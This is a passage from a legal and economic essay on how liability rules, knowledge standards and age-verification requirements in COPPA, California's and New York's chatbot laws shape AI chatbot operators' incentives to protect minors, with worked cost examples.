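| Penalties of five times the harm | $2 million | $3.3 million |
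| Mandatory records that make 60 percent of the harm provable either way | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Monitoring results that nobody can use against the operator | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
| The same protection, with penalties of twice the harm | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Penalties of five times the harm, reduced to one and two-thirds for operators that monitor and report | $2 million | $1.3 million |

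Raising penalties because offenders often escape would restore the operator's incentive to check ages, but it would also make the monitoring problem worse. If the penalty were five times the harm, the operator would pay $2 million without the age check and $1.2 million with it. Monitoring, however, triples the provable share, so it lowers the operator's liability only if it cuts the harm by more than two-thirds. Hamdani and Klement reach a similar conclusion about professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction. They show that harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

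A duty to keep records works in the example without higher penalties, because the operator can no longer make harm harder to prove by choosing not to look for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for such duties in general, because without them developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. It quotes legal advice that warns companies against documenting dangers in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same behavior in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

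The details of the duty to keep records matter because the operator designs the system that makes them. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, studies AI systems that act as doctors and points out that their developers can design the records that determine their own future liability. Chan also finds that liability works best when the record separates the system's errors from the patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease. A chatbot operator could similarly delete conversations after a month, or keep a girl's remarks about feeling hopeless but not record which version of the model answered her. A useful duty would cover the conversation, the model version, the filter settings and any warnings the system raised. But it would also require the operator to store intimate conversations with teenagers, which hackers could steal and parents might demand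 to read.

In the example, protecting test and monitoring results isn't enough to make the operator investigate. Protection removes the penalty for looking, but the operator pays for so little of the harm that it would still rather save the $300,000. Penalties would also have to rise, and doubling them would be enough.

By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had tried something like this with pollution, giving companies some form of privilege for their environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that it works well. A privilege that keeps audit results from all outsiders also prevents anyone from using them against the individuals responsible. A narrower rule could let the results be used against individuals but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman think few companies would trust such a rule, because officials who had read an audit report would have to ignore what they knew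 and prove the case against the company from other evidence.

Tests with simulated minors show how a chatbot tends to behave, but an operator may not run them if they will become the main evidence against it, so it makes sense to protect them. It also makes sense to leave records of real conversations open to courts, because without them a harmed child's parents may have no case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a conditional protection for testing by outside researchers and auditors. They would have to test in good faith under published rules and disclose problems responsibly, and they could lose the protection if they didn't. Such a rule would not by itself solve the problem of laws that make it a crime to generate certain images even in a test.

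Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed regime in which every company pays something for the harm it causes, but a company that monitors, investigates and reports pays much less. In the last row of the table, the penalties offset the difference in the provable share, so the operator's cost equals society's cost in both cases and it chooses to monitor.

The discount must also be large enough to make the operator report the harm it finds, and it must be larger where unreported harm is less likely to be discovered. Suppose monitoring reveals a conversation that did $10,000 of harm. The operator pays about $16,700 if it reports the conversation, and $50,000 if it stays silent and someone else discovers the harm. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, silence costs $15,000 on average, so the operator stays silent. At 40 percent, silence costs $20,000 on average, so the operator reports.

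Nobody knows these percentages for real chatbots, so a court would have to guess. Arlen and Kraakman accept that their regime requires a lot of information, but argue that even a poorly specified duty to monitor produces some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. Federal sentencing guidelines had provided a mixed regime since 1991 by reducing corporate penalties for compliance efforts, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the guidelines did not give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

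The mixed regime is also an argument against a complete verification defence, because an operator that owes nothing after a proper check has no financial reason to prevent the remaining harm. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen opposes a compliance defence for companies but favours agreements in which prosecutors defer or drop charges. A legislature could follow the same logic by letting a proper age check remove criminal liability and most civil penalties while leaving the operator liable for damages.

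### How far wilful blindness repairs the knowledge rule

Under the knowledge rule, an operator that chooses not to learn its users' ages may still be liable for some harm to minors, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. But the doctrine requires a belief that a user is probably a minor, and only 5 percent of the users in the example are minors. Suppose 20,000 users complain about their eighth-grade teachers or mention their thirteenth birthdays, and 15,000 of them are minors. If employees notice this and decide not to ask, a court could reasonably treat the operator as knowing. The operator would then owe $600,000 for the harm to those minors. Checking all 20,000 users at $1 each would cost only $20,000, so it would check them. The doctrine would still not cover the other 35,000 minors, who account for $1.4 million of expected harm.

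Willful blindness requires that the operator first suspect a user is a minor. An operator that never builds software to look for signs of age has no suspicion to avoid confirming. The doctrine can therefore shift the incentive to an earlier stage, so that operators avoid knowledge by not building the software instead of by not asking a suspected minor her age. If an operator does build it, a prosecutor may have to argue that a score in a database counts as the company's belief even though no person saw the score.

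Wilful blindness is easier to prove against managers. If an executive cancels a study of users' ages after a lawyer warns that the results will be bad, an identifiable person suspected a problem and decided not to confirm it. This is strong evidence about the operator's general problem with underage users, but it doesn't show that anyone suspected a particular girl was a minor. The evidence also depends on a record of the conversation, which a careful lawyer will have advised against making.

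Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law & Economics has proposed that moderating content should not create a presumption that an online platform knew about all similar content. Under his proposal, a platform would still fail to take reasonable care if it did not remove something it knew or should have known was illegal (Sperry, 2023, *What Does NetChoice v. Bonta Mean for KOSA*). A version for chatbots could say that running age-estimation software does not prove knowledge of every user's age, but that ignoring a clear warning about one user counts against the operator. This would reduce the legal risk of checking users' ages and increase the risk of ignoring the results. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, so a legislature would have to replace much of the knowledge rule to repair it properly.

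### Turning minors away

An operator that has identified which users are minors may decide not to serve them. Suppose the safer version costs $300,000 a year to run and each of the 45,000 identified minors brings in $4 a year, or $180,000. The operator would close their accounts. If the safer version was worth $20 a year to each of them, the minors would together lose $900,000 of value a year. Any rule that leads operators to identify minors can have this effect. Strict liability strengthens the effect, because the operator also pays for any harm to them on the safer version.

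Character.AI took roughly this course in October 2025. After several lawsuits, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). In the meantime, it limited these chats to two hours a day. It also introduced a new age-assurance system and said it was working on other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The case shows that ordinary lawsuits and public pressure can lead a company to withdraw a feature from minors without any strict liability statute.

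News organisations predicted something similar under California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law that would have restricted how online services used children's data. In 2023 a federal court temporarily blocked the law, partly because of evidence that companies might bar all children instead of working out what each could safely see. Sperry quotes a brief that called it "almost certain" that news organisations and others would keep under-18s away from online news. These predictions came from opponents of the law and deserve some skepticism, but the reasoning is sound, since a newspaper earns little from 14-year-olds and so has little to lose by excluding them.

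Withdrawal can be a good result. Arlen and Kraakman count it as an advantage of strict liability that a company must consider the full cost of an activity when deciding how much of it to do. Under negligence, a careful company can continue even if the remaining harm outweighs the benefits. If a romantic companion does more harm than good to 13-year-olds even with reasonable precautions, a legislature should want the operator to stop offering it to them. Withdrawing a homework helper would probably be a loss. An operator could also release a doubtful feature to verified adults first and study it before deciding whether to offer it to teenagers. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a different setting, where the danger is that attackers will misuse a powerful system, and finds that the best choice may be to withhold the system, release it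 in stages or release it immediately, depending on the circumstances.

### Filtering too much

Adults bear much of the loss when an operator is too cautious about age. Suppose the age check wrongly classifies 2 percent of the 950,000 adults, or 19,000 people, as minors. By demanding stronger evidence of adulthood, the operator could catch 95 percent of the minors instead of 90 percent, but it would misclassify 10 percent of the adults. This would protect another 2,500 minors and prevent $100,000 of harm, but it would put another 76,000 adults on the restricted version. Society would be worse off if the restriction cost each of those adults more than about $1.32. A strictly liable operator would count the full $100,000, but it would count the adults' losses only to the extent that they cancelled their subscriptions. A verification defence removes this incentive to be too cautious, because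 an operator that has used an approved method gains nothing from extra caution.

Adults misclassified as minors lose less if they can correct the mistake. OpenAI says that when it is not confident about a ChatGPT user's age, it defaults to the under-18 experience and gives adults ways to verify that they are older. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a new prediction can move an account from the adult version to the under-18 one, and that successful verification removes the restrictions. Verification doesn't help adults who lack documents or who would rather give up a conversation about depression than attach an identity document to their account.

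Operators may also filter the chatbot's replies too heavily, as the bookseller's case suggested. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) argues that platforms that risk liability for users' posts are overcautious partly because a platform, unlike a post's author, has no particular interest in publishing it. A chatbot operator has somewhat more interest in its output, because the replies are the product it sells. If its chatbot refused to discuss anything painful, many users would leave for a competitor. But that risk is a weak deterrent to excessive filtering when every competitor faces the same law, and a weaker one when the users are teenagers who pay nothing.

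Hua and Spier's model suggests that reducing liability could limit the overcaution. In the model, the best level of platform liability can be lower than the harm that the outside firms cannot pay for, because full liability can lead to excessive auditing. Suppose a companion app that cannot pay damages gains $5 from each user, pays the developer $3 of that as a fee, and does $6 of harm. Blocking the app saves society $1 a user, but it saves a fully liable developer $3, since the developer avoids $6 in damages and loses only its fee. The developer might therefore spend $2 a user on vetting to prevent a $1 loss to society.

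Reducing damages is hard to defend to a harmed girl's parents, and it would weaken the incentive to check ages where most harm already goes unproved. A legislature could instead penalise unnecessary blocking, which a regulator could measure with the adult test accounts suggested earlier.

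## Duties that begin with actual knowledge: COPPA and California's chatbot law

In the last section's cost comparison, an operator liable only for harm to users it knew were minors had no reason to check ages. Two American laws rely on knowledge in roughly this way. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a federal law on children's data, and its detailed rule has applied since 2000. California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

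### When COPPA applies

Among other things, COPPA requires covered services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, COPPA covers commercial services directed to children under 13. It also covers a general-audience service if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13.

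The law already requires services aimed mainly at children to treat every user as a child, as the FTC noted in a 2026 policy statement, so these services gain nothing by not asking users' ages. This rule would cover a reading tutor for seven-year-olds but not a general assistant, because a service does not count as directed to children "just because some children visit", in the FTC wording that Inside Privacy quotes.

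COPPA does not require general-audience services to investigate their users' ages, but if they ask, they must act on the answer. Under the FTC's guidance, an operator has actual knowledge if it requests a date of birth and a user enters one that makes her ten. It may also have actual knowledge if it asks what grade she is in and she answers. If she enters a false date that makes her 19, that answer does not give the operator actual knowledge.

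This guidance is harder to apply to conversations. The FTC's examples involve either an answer to the operator's own question or a human representative, such as an employee of an advertising network who hears from a worried parent. If a ten-year-old tells a chatbot, unprompted, that she hates fifth grade, and only software processes the remark, her case fits neither kind of example. The operator could argue that it lacked actual knowledge of her age.

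COPPA would not have helped the 14-year-old in the opening example even if she had given her real birth date, because it covers only children under 13 and regulates what companies collect from them, not what a chatbot tells them.

### How regulators show that a company knew

In September 2025 the Justice Department, on a referral from the FTC, sued the operator of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, and its chief executive, alleging among other things that the company had broken the COPPA rule. According to The Record, the FTC said that 116,000 users had told the app in 2022 that they were under 13, and that parents had complained. The complaint also relied on the company's description of Sendit as a "Gen Alpha social networking app", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Generation Alpha usually means people born after 2010.

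If these allegations are true, the company could have avoided much of its knowledge that users were children by never asking for birth dates. The FTC would then have lacked its most striking number. The parents' complaints would still have shown knowledge, but presumably of far fewer children.

The complaint in a case against Disney, which ended in a $10 million settlement, alleged that the company had failed to label some of its YouTube videos "Made for Kids", according to National Law Review's *Court Approves Disney’s $10 Million FTC Settlement Resolving COPPA Enforcement Action* (2026). That label turns off certain data collection and targeted advertising. The case did not depend on what users had told Disney. When a case concerns material made for children, regulators can use the material itself as evidence and need not show that anyone knew a particular viewer's age. Even a company that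 doesn't ask its users' ages almost certainly knows what material it has made.

### Has COPPA discouraged age checks?

The evidence that COPPA has led general services to avoid learning users' ages is indirect. Popular chatbots officially admit users from 13, the age at which COPPA stops applying, and many have accepted whatever birth date a user types. A company might do this to keep young users without knowing they are under 13, or because it is cheap and the company has not thought much about it.

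Another obstacle is that checking a nine-year-old's age may involve collecting her personal information, which COPPA forbids without a parent's consent. FTC leaders acknowledged that companies perceived a tension here, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026). On February 25, 2026, the agency responded with a policy statement, promising not to bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting information without consent to determine a user's age. The agency evidently thought operators needed encouragement to check ages, although this doesn't show how many had been avoiding it.

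The promise comes with conditions on how companies reuse, keep and secure the information. The law firm Alston & Bird also points out that a company that identifies a user as under 13 may acquire actual knowledge and have to comply with COPPA in full. The FTC has therefore removed a penalty for checking ages, but not the duties that may follow when a company finds a child. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, described age verification as a tool for identifying when existing obligations apply. An operator that wants to avoid those obligations still has a reason not to check.

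### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. According to *SB 300* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify as companion chatbots.

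The text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives an operator three duties toward a user it "knows is a minor":

- It must tell the minor that she is talking to an AI.
- At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind her to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly telling her to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

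Other duties apply whatever the user's age. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

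Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater.

The girl in the opening example could do little with the sexual part of this law. The operator had a birth date that made her 19, so it would deny knowing that she was a minor. Even if it had known, the messages were text, and the law's rule on sexual material covers only "visual" material. She would therefore have to show that the chatbot directly told her to engage in sexual conduct and that the operator's precautions were unreasonable. Her self-harm claim is more promising because the required protocol covers users of any age. She and the operator would dispute whether it maintained a proper protocol and whether its failure to do so caused her injury.

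### SB 300 and the end of "reasonable measures"

In January 2026, Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, tried to tighten it by amending SB 300, previously a bill about public officials' conflicts of interest. The new text applied the three duties to minors when an operator "has actual knowledge" of the user's age. It also required the operator to "prevent" the sexual output, whereas SB 243 requires only reasonable measures to prevent it. The amendment removed the word "visual" from the ban and extended the ban to "facilitating the exchange of" sexually explicit material.

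The change from "knows" to "actual knowledge" caused some confusion. The official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) describes the standard as constructive knowledge, which covers what an operator should have known. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the bill partly for that reason, but the operative text required actual knowledge. If anything, the new wording would have made it harder to argue that an operator "knows" what it should have noticed.

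The other change, removing the reference to reasonable measures, mattered more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would make operators liable for sexually explicit content "regardless of the measures they take". Three business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce, called the result a "de facto strict liability regime". They objected that one failure could lead to a lawsuit however good the safeguards were, and that the bill would treat a careful company like one that had done nothing. The committee replied in its analysis that if companies really faced so much liability, this raised significant questions about whether their products were safe for minors. That is a fair reply to a company whose filter often fails, but it is less convincing when failures are very rare, since no filter is perfect.

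SB 300 thus reversed the pattern of statutory rape: it required knowledge of the age and was strict about the output.

Suppose an operator has identified 45,000 minors, each of whom has 200 conversations a year. If its filter lets prohibited material through once in 100,000 conversations, it fails 90 times a year. If every failure injured someone who sued, the operator would owe $90,000 under SB 300, at $1,000 a violation. If the filter failed once in 1,000 conversations, it would owe $9 million. Under SB 243, it owes nothing in either case if a court considers the filter reasonable, so SB 300 would have given it a much stronger reason to improve a filter that was already reasonable. But the operator would owe nothing under either version if it had never identified those minors, so SB 300 would also have given it a stronger reason to avoid learning which users were minors.

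The First Amendment cases discussed earlier give a legislature more room to be strict about age than about output, which counts against SB 300's approach. But the bill's limit to known minors would have helped it in court. An operator worried about liability could filter those accounts heavily without reducing adults' access to lawful material, which was the main concern in *Smith*. The filtering would instead restrict teenagers, whose questions about contraception a chatbot might no longer answer.

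The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to none, and two Assembly committees approved it. An Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, according to CalMatters, and the session ended without a final vote. Padilla's other chatbot bill, SB 1119, became law in September. It deletes SB 243's three duties to users known to be minors, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows.

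### Deemed knowledge

A legislature can keep the words "actual knowledge" and still make ignorance less useful by defining what counts as knowing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, does this in a model bill for American states. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a developer or operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor in any of these situations:

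- The user identifies herself as a minor when she creates an account.
- She states her age or birthday to the chatbot.
- She tells the chatbot her grade, her year in school, or that she attends an elementary, middle, junior high or high school.
- Some other circumstance applies that a state agency has listed after a formal rulemaking process.

This is deemed knowledge, which the law attributes to a company whether or not anyone there was aware of the facts. If the 14-year-old had claimed to be 19 at sign-up and mentioned ninth grade a week later, the operator would count as knowing that she was a minor, even if no employee had noticed the remark and no program had flagged it. Unlike wilful blindness, deemed knowledge requires no prior suspicion, so an operator gains nothing by refusing to build software that detects signs of age.

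The model bill forbids operators to train models on minors' conversations. It suggests a minimum civil penalty of $7,500 for each negligent violation and counts each affected minor as a separate violation. At that minimum, an operator that negligently trained a model on the conversations of 15,000 users who had told the chatbot they were in middle school would owe at least $112.5 million.

The list is still a rough guide to age. It misses a girl who never mentions school or her birthday, and teenagers may stop mentioning them once they learn that doing so gets them a restricted chatbot. Read literally, it also covers some adults, because "year in school" includes a 20-year-old who says she is in her second year of college. The bill gives the operator no express way to show that it was right about her age. In a criminal statute, that omission would invite the objection to irrebuttable presumptions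 that Owens raised in Maryland. The objection is weaker here because the penalties are civil and each item on the list depends on a stated fact.

The model bill hardly needs deemed knowledge for physical and psychological injuries. A separate section makes developers and operators liable for any actual injury their chatbot causes a user, even if they took all reasonable care and no safer reasonable design was available. That section covers users of every age, so an injured minor would not have to prove that anyone knew her age.

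California has already enacted a form of deemed knowledge in its Digital Age Assurance Act. When someone downloads and launches an app, its maker must request a signal about the user's age range from the operating system or app store. Once the maker receives the signal, it is treated as having actual knowledge of that age range, even if it wilfully disregards the signal, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*. This closes more of the gap than the model bill does, because the maker must also request the signal. But the signal's accuracy depends on the information behind it, and a child using her mother's tablet may well be identified as an adult.

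### Should duties wait for knowledge?

Privacy is the best argument for a knowledge standard. To find one 14-year-old, an operator may have to check the ages of many adults, either by asking for documents or by analysing what they write. People tell companion chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some would stop if they had to identify themselves first. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the digital policy group Public Knowledge, opposes broad age restrictions because they could keep both adults and children from using chatbots to express themselves. Fairness is another argument. The operator of a small app that collects no names may be unable to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and it seems harsh to make the operator pay for a mistake anyone would have made.

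These are better arguments against compulsory identity checks than for excusing ignorance in general. A negligence standard would already protect the small app's provider if it could not tell that a user was a minor, because it would not have been careless. Privacy is also an awkward argument for a company that stores months of a user's conversations and uses them to personalise its replies. The company already has the information, and the question is whether it may ignore what that information shows about the user's age.

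An operator that cannot distinguish minors from adults could also give every user the protections meant for minors, as COPPA requires of services aimed mainly at children. How reasonable this is depends on how much adults lose. They lose little if a chatbot refers every suicidal user to a crisis line, which SB 243 sensibly requires regardless of age. They would lose much more if it refused to discuss sex with anyone. The case for a duty that depends on age, and therefore for some rule about the operator's knowledge of age, is strongest for sexual content.

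### What operators did anyway

In 2025 and 2026, two of the best-known operators estimated their users' ages, using systems the law did not require. OpenAI's age prediction and Character.AI's age-assurance system, both described earlier, gave the companies more knowledge of their users' ages, and so more users to whom they owed SB 243's duties. Operators responding only to knowledge rules should have avoided estimating ages, so those rules alone do not explain what these two companies did.

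Lawsuits are a more likely explanation for these restrictions. According to Public Knowledge, Character.AI introduced a more restrictive model for under-18s after Megan Garcia sued it. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose family sued. Both suits made nearly identical claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. These claims generally don't require proof that the company knew a particular user's age, so not knowing is a much weaker defence than it is under SB 243, and an operator that never tried to find out may look careless to a jury. The publicity was also damaging, regardless of the outcome in court.

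The companies had other reasons. The day after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, which gave the company a commercial reason to separate adults from minors. Legislators were also considering harsher laws. Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots would not engage in harmful conversations, and a company might well have expected legislators to try again.

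SB 243 was probably too mild to discourage age estimation much. Once an operator knows that a user is 15, it must provide some notices and a reasonable filter, which cost little compared with a wrongful death suit. SB 300 would have made that knowledge more burdensome, and COPPA's parental consent requirement is expensive enough that many services prefer to exclude children under 13. OpenAI and Character.AI were also under unusual pressure because reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers were watching them. A little-known companion app faces much less of that pressure, so a knowledge rule may still give it a good reason not to ask users' ages.

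## Verify first: New York's bill on AI companions for minors

A New York chatbot law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will make it harder for operators to avoid asking their users' ages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), an operator may provide "unsafe AI companion features" to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor", which means someone the operator actually knows is under 18. The operator must also have used a permitted method of age assurance to determine that the user is not a covered minor.

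The law lists twelve categories of unsafe feature. Some are predictable, such as producing sexually explicit content, promoting suicide or urging a user to keep the conversations secret. Others cover much of what chatbots ordinarily do, including flattery, outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and the use of personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. For example, a tutoring chatbot that recalls on Tuesday that a girl was anxious about fractions on Monday is probably using an unsafe feature under the law.

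The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, not only products sold as companions. It exempts internal business tools, as well as customer service, research and technical assistance bots that cannot discuss anything else. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

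### Four users

Suppose an operator offers romantic role-play. The law clearly covers this because the chatbot claims a personal relationship with the user. The table shows how the two conditions apply to four possible users.

| User | Does the operator know she is a minor? | Has it used a permitted check? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known minor | Yes | Either way | Yes |
| Unchecked minor | No | No | Yes |
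| Unchecked adult | No | No | Yes |
| Minor who wrongly passed a permitted check | No | Yes | Apparently not |

A user the operator knows to be a minor is a covered minor, so the operator fails the first condition whatever else it did. The bill makes no exception for parental consent.

The unchecked minor is the girl in the opening example, who typed a birth date that made her 19. Because the operator didn't know her age, she is not a "covered minor", and under COPPA or SB 243 that lack of knowledge would normally protect the operator from liability. Under New York's bill, the operator still fails the second condition because it never checked her age.

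A provider commits the same violation when it fails to check an adult user's age, even if the role-play does her no harm. Although the law is about children, this rule lets an investigator prove a violation with a single test account in the name of a 30-year-old. Driving without a licence is an offence even for people who drive well, for a similar reason.

The minor who wrongly passed is the only one of the four whom the operator may lawfully serve. The operator does not know that she is a minor and has used a permitted method, so it appears to meet both conditions. It meets the first only because the definition of "covered minor" requires actual knowledge. If the term had meant anyone under 18, the operator would fail that condition even after an excellent check, and its liability as to age would be absolute. By requiring actual knowledge, the legislature in effect created a verification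 defence without calling it one. The law firm Fox Rothschild reached a similar conclusion before the governor signed, writing that the law "effectively shifts the burden toward affirmative age assurance" despite its wording.

That wording is flawed because, read literally, it lets an operator comply without checking anything. To determine that a user is "not a covered minor", the operator need only determine that it doesn't know she is a minor. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, since another section refers to determining the user's "minor or adult status".

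The girl might pass the check and then mention ninth grade a week later. If that remark gives the operator actual knowledge, the earlier check no longer protects it, because both conditions must hold. But unlike the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the law doesn't define actual knowledge, so an operator could dispute the effect of such a remark, just as it could under COPPA.

### The penalty and the permitted methods

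The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution, the operator's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law creates no crime and gives families no express right to sue under it. It also doesn't specify whether to count violations by user, conversation or message, which could change the total a thousandfold. The definition of "responsible party" includes individuals who control an operator's compliance, but no other provision uses the term, so it probably adds no personal liability for executives.

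The bill voids contract terms that shift liability to a person in exchange for access, so an operator could not require a teenager who lied about her age, or her parents, to pay the operator's penalty.

The permitted methods come from rules that New York's attorney general wrote for social media under an earlier law, the SAFE for Kids Act. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* gives their effective date as January 25, 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law takes effect. Until the rules take effect, operators must use a "reasonable age assurance method" that meets standards in the chatbot law. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep little data. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator.

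The operator may also believe a user who says she is a minor, but it may not rely on a user's word that she is an adult. This difference is sensible because plenty of 15-year-olds pretend to be adults, while few adults would lie about their age to get a restricted chatbot.

The operator may use information collected for a check only for that check, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless other New York or federal law requires it to be kept. This protects users but complicates the operator's defence, because it may have to show two years later that it checked a particular girl when it no longer has the selfie or the document. Presumably it may keep a record that an account passed on a certain date by a certain method, because that is a result and not information it collected. The attorney general could settle this by rule.

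### California's alternative

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

An operator that chooses the second course must, by default, prevent the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations or sending push notifications, and limit users to an hour at a sitting and two hours a day. The text on GovBuddy lets an operator relax those defaults for someone without a linked parent only if it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". This reverses the usual knowledge standard. An operator that doesn't know a user's age has no duties under COPPA, but under this bill it must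 keep treating her as a child.

Read literally, New York's bill also lets an operator skip age checks if it withholds every listed feature from all users. But adults would then get a chatbot with no opinions, flattery or memory of earlier conversations, which for a companion app would effectively mean shutting down.

The two laws differ more in what they require once a user is known to be a minor. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful outputs. Its civil penalties require at least negligence, and run up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue for damages. New York does not require negligence. Its law covers features that generate a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, so one failure of a good filter could be a violation. An operator would argue that a rare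 failure is not a "design feature", and it might win, but relying on that argument would be risky.

California also counts penalties by affected child, so an operator that never checked an adult owes no penalty on her account.

California prefers the device or app store signal described earlier, which is less demanding than New York's check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that this system depends on users supplying a birth date or age. The girl in the opening example got through that kind of check.

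SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the new duties don't start until July 1, 2027. For the six months in between, a California operator that knows a user is 14 may owe her fewer specific duties than it does now, although the suicide protocol for all users remains.

### How age checks work, and how often they fail

The most familiar check compares a photograph of an identity document with a live picture of the user. Other checks don't use documents. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes a vendor that checks whether an email address has been used with companies such as mortgage lenders and utilities. Somebody whose address appears in a lender's records is probably an adult, but a 19-year-old who lives with her parents may not appear in any such records.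 OpenAI predicts age from account activity, and other software estimates it from a selfie.

Age estimates from faces have errors, so the operator has to decide how old someone must look before letting them in. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the operator admits everyone whose estimated age is at least 18, about 37 percent of 17-year-olds will pass. If it raises the threshold to 23, only about 2 percent will, but it will also stop about 63 percent of 22-year-olds and about 1 percent of 30-year-olds. The operator would have to send the people it stops to another check.

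A single accuracy figure means little without the ages of the people tested. With a threshold of 18, the same software stops about 95 percent of 13-year-olds and 63 percent of 17-year-olds, so a vendor could improve its score by testing more 13-year-olds.

Published results suggest that errors are common. An Australian government trial reported in 2025 that face estimation correctly recognised about 92 percent of people aged 18 or over, but was less reliable for people within two or three years of 16, the age limit Australia had chosen for social media. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2024 that error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. For chatbots, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. That system was still under development and may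 have improved since.

New York's social media rules set out a framework for judging whether an age-verification method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). They do not require a particular technology. The accuracy standard matters for chatbots because the error rate the state accepts determines how many minors an operator may serve without liability.

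### A million users

A hypothetical operator has 1,000,000 users, all in New York, and 10 percent of them are minors. It offers a feature on New York's list. Its age check catches 95 percent of minors, which is optimistic compared with the OpenAI figure, and wrongly flags 10 percent of adults, which is roughly in line with the Australian result.

The check flags 95,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 90,000 of the 900,000 adults. Almost half of the 185,000 people it flags are therefore adults, even though it is right about nine adults in ten, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

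The next table shows the operator's maximum exposure if each unlawfully served user counts as one violation at $25,000. The absolute liability rule is hypothetical. It would penalise the operator for every minor who gets the feature, whatever checks the operator made.

| Rule | Without a check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability | $2.5 billion | $125 million |
| New York's rule | $25 billion | $0 |

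No court would award $25 billion, $22.5 billion of it for serving adults, but the differences between the table's cells are still useful. Both rules give the operator an overwhelming reason to adopt the check. Once it has, absolute liability still gives it a reason to worry about the 5,000 minors who passed, while New York's rule doesn't.

Whether the extra worry is desirable depends on how the operator responds. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 99 percent of minors but flag 30 percent of adults. It would let 4,000 fewer minors pass, which would cut the operator's exposure under absolute liability by up to $100 million, but it would flag another 180,000 adults. The operator would come out ahead unless losing each of those adults cost it more than about $555. Very few chatbot users are worth that much, so absolute liability would push the operator to adopt the stricter threshold, which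 New York's rule does not do.

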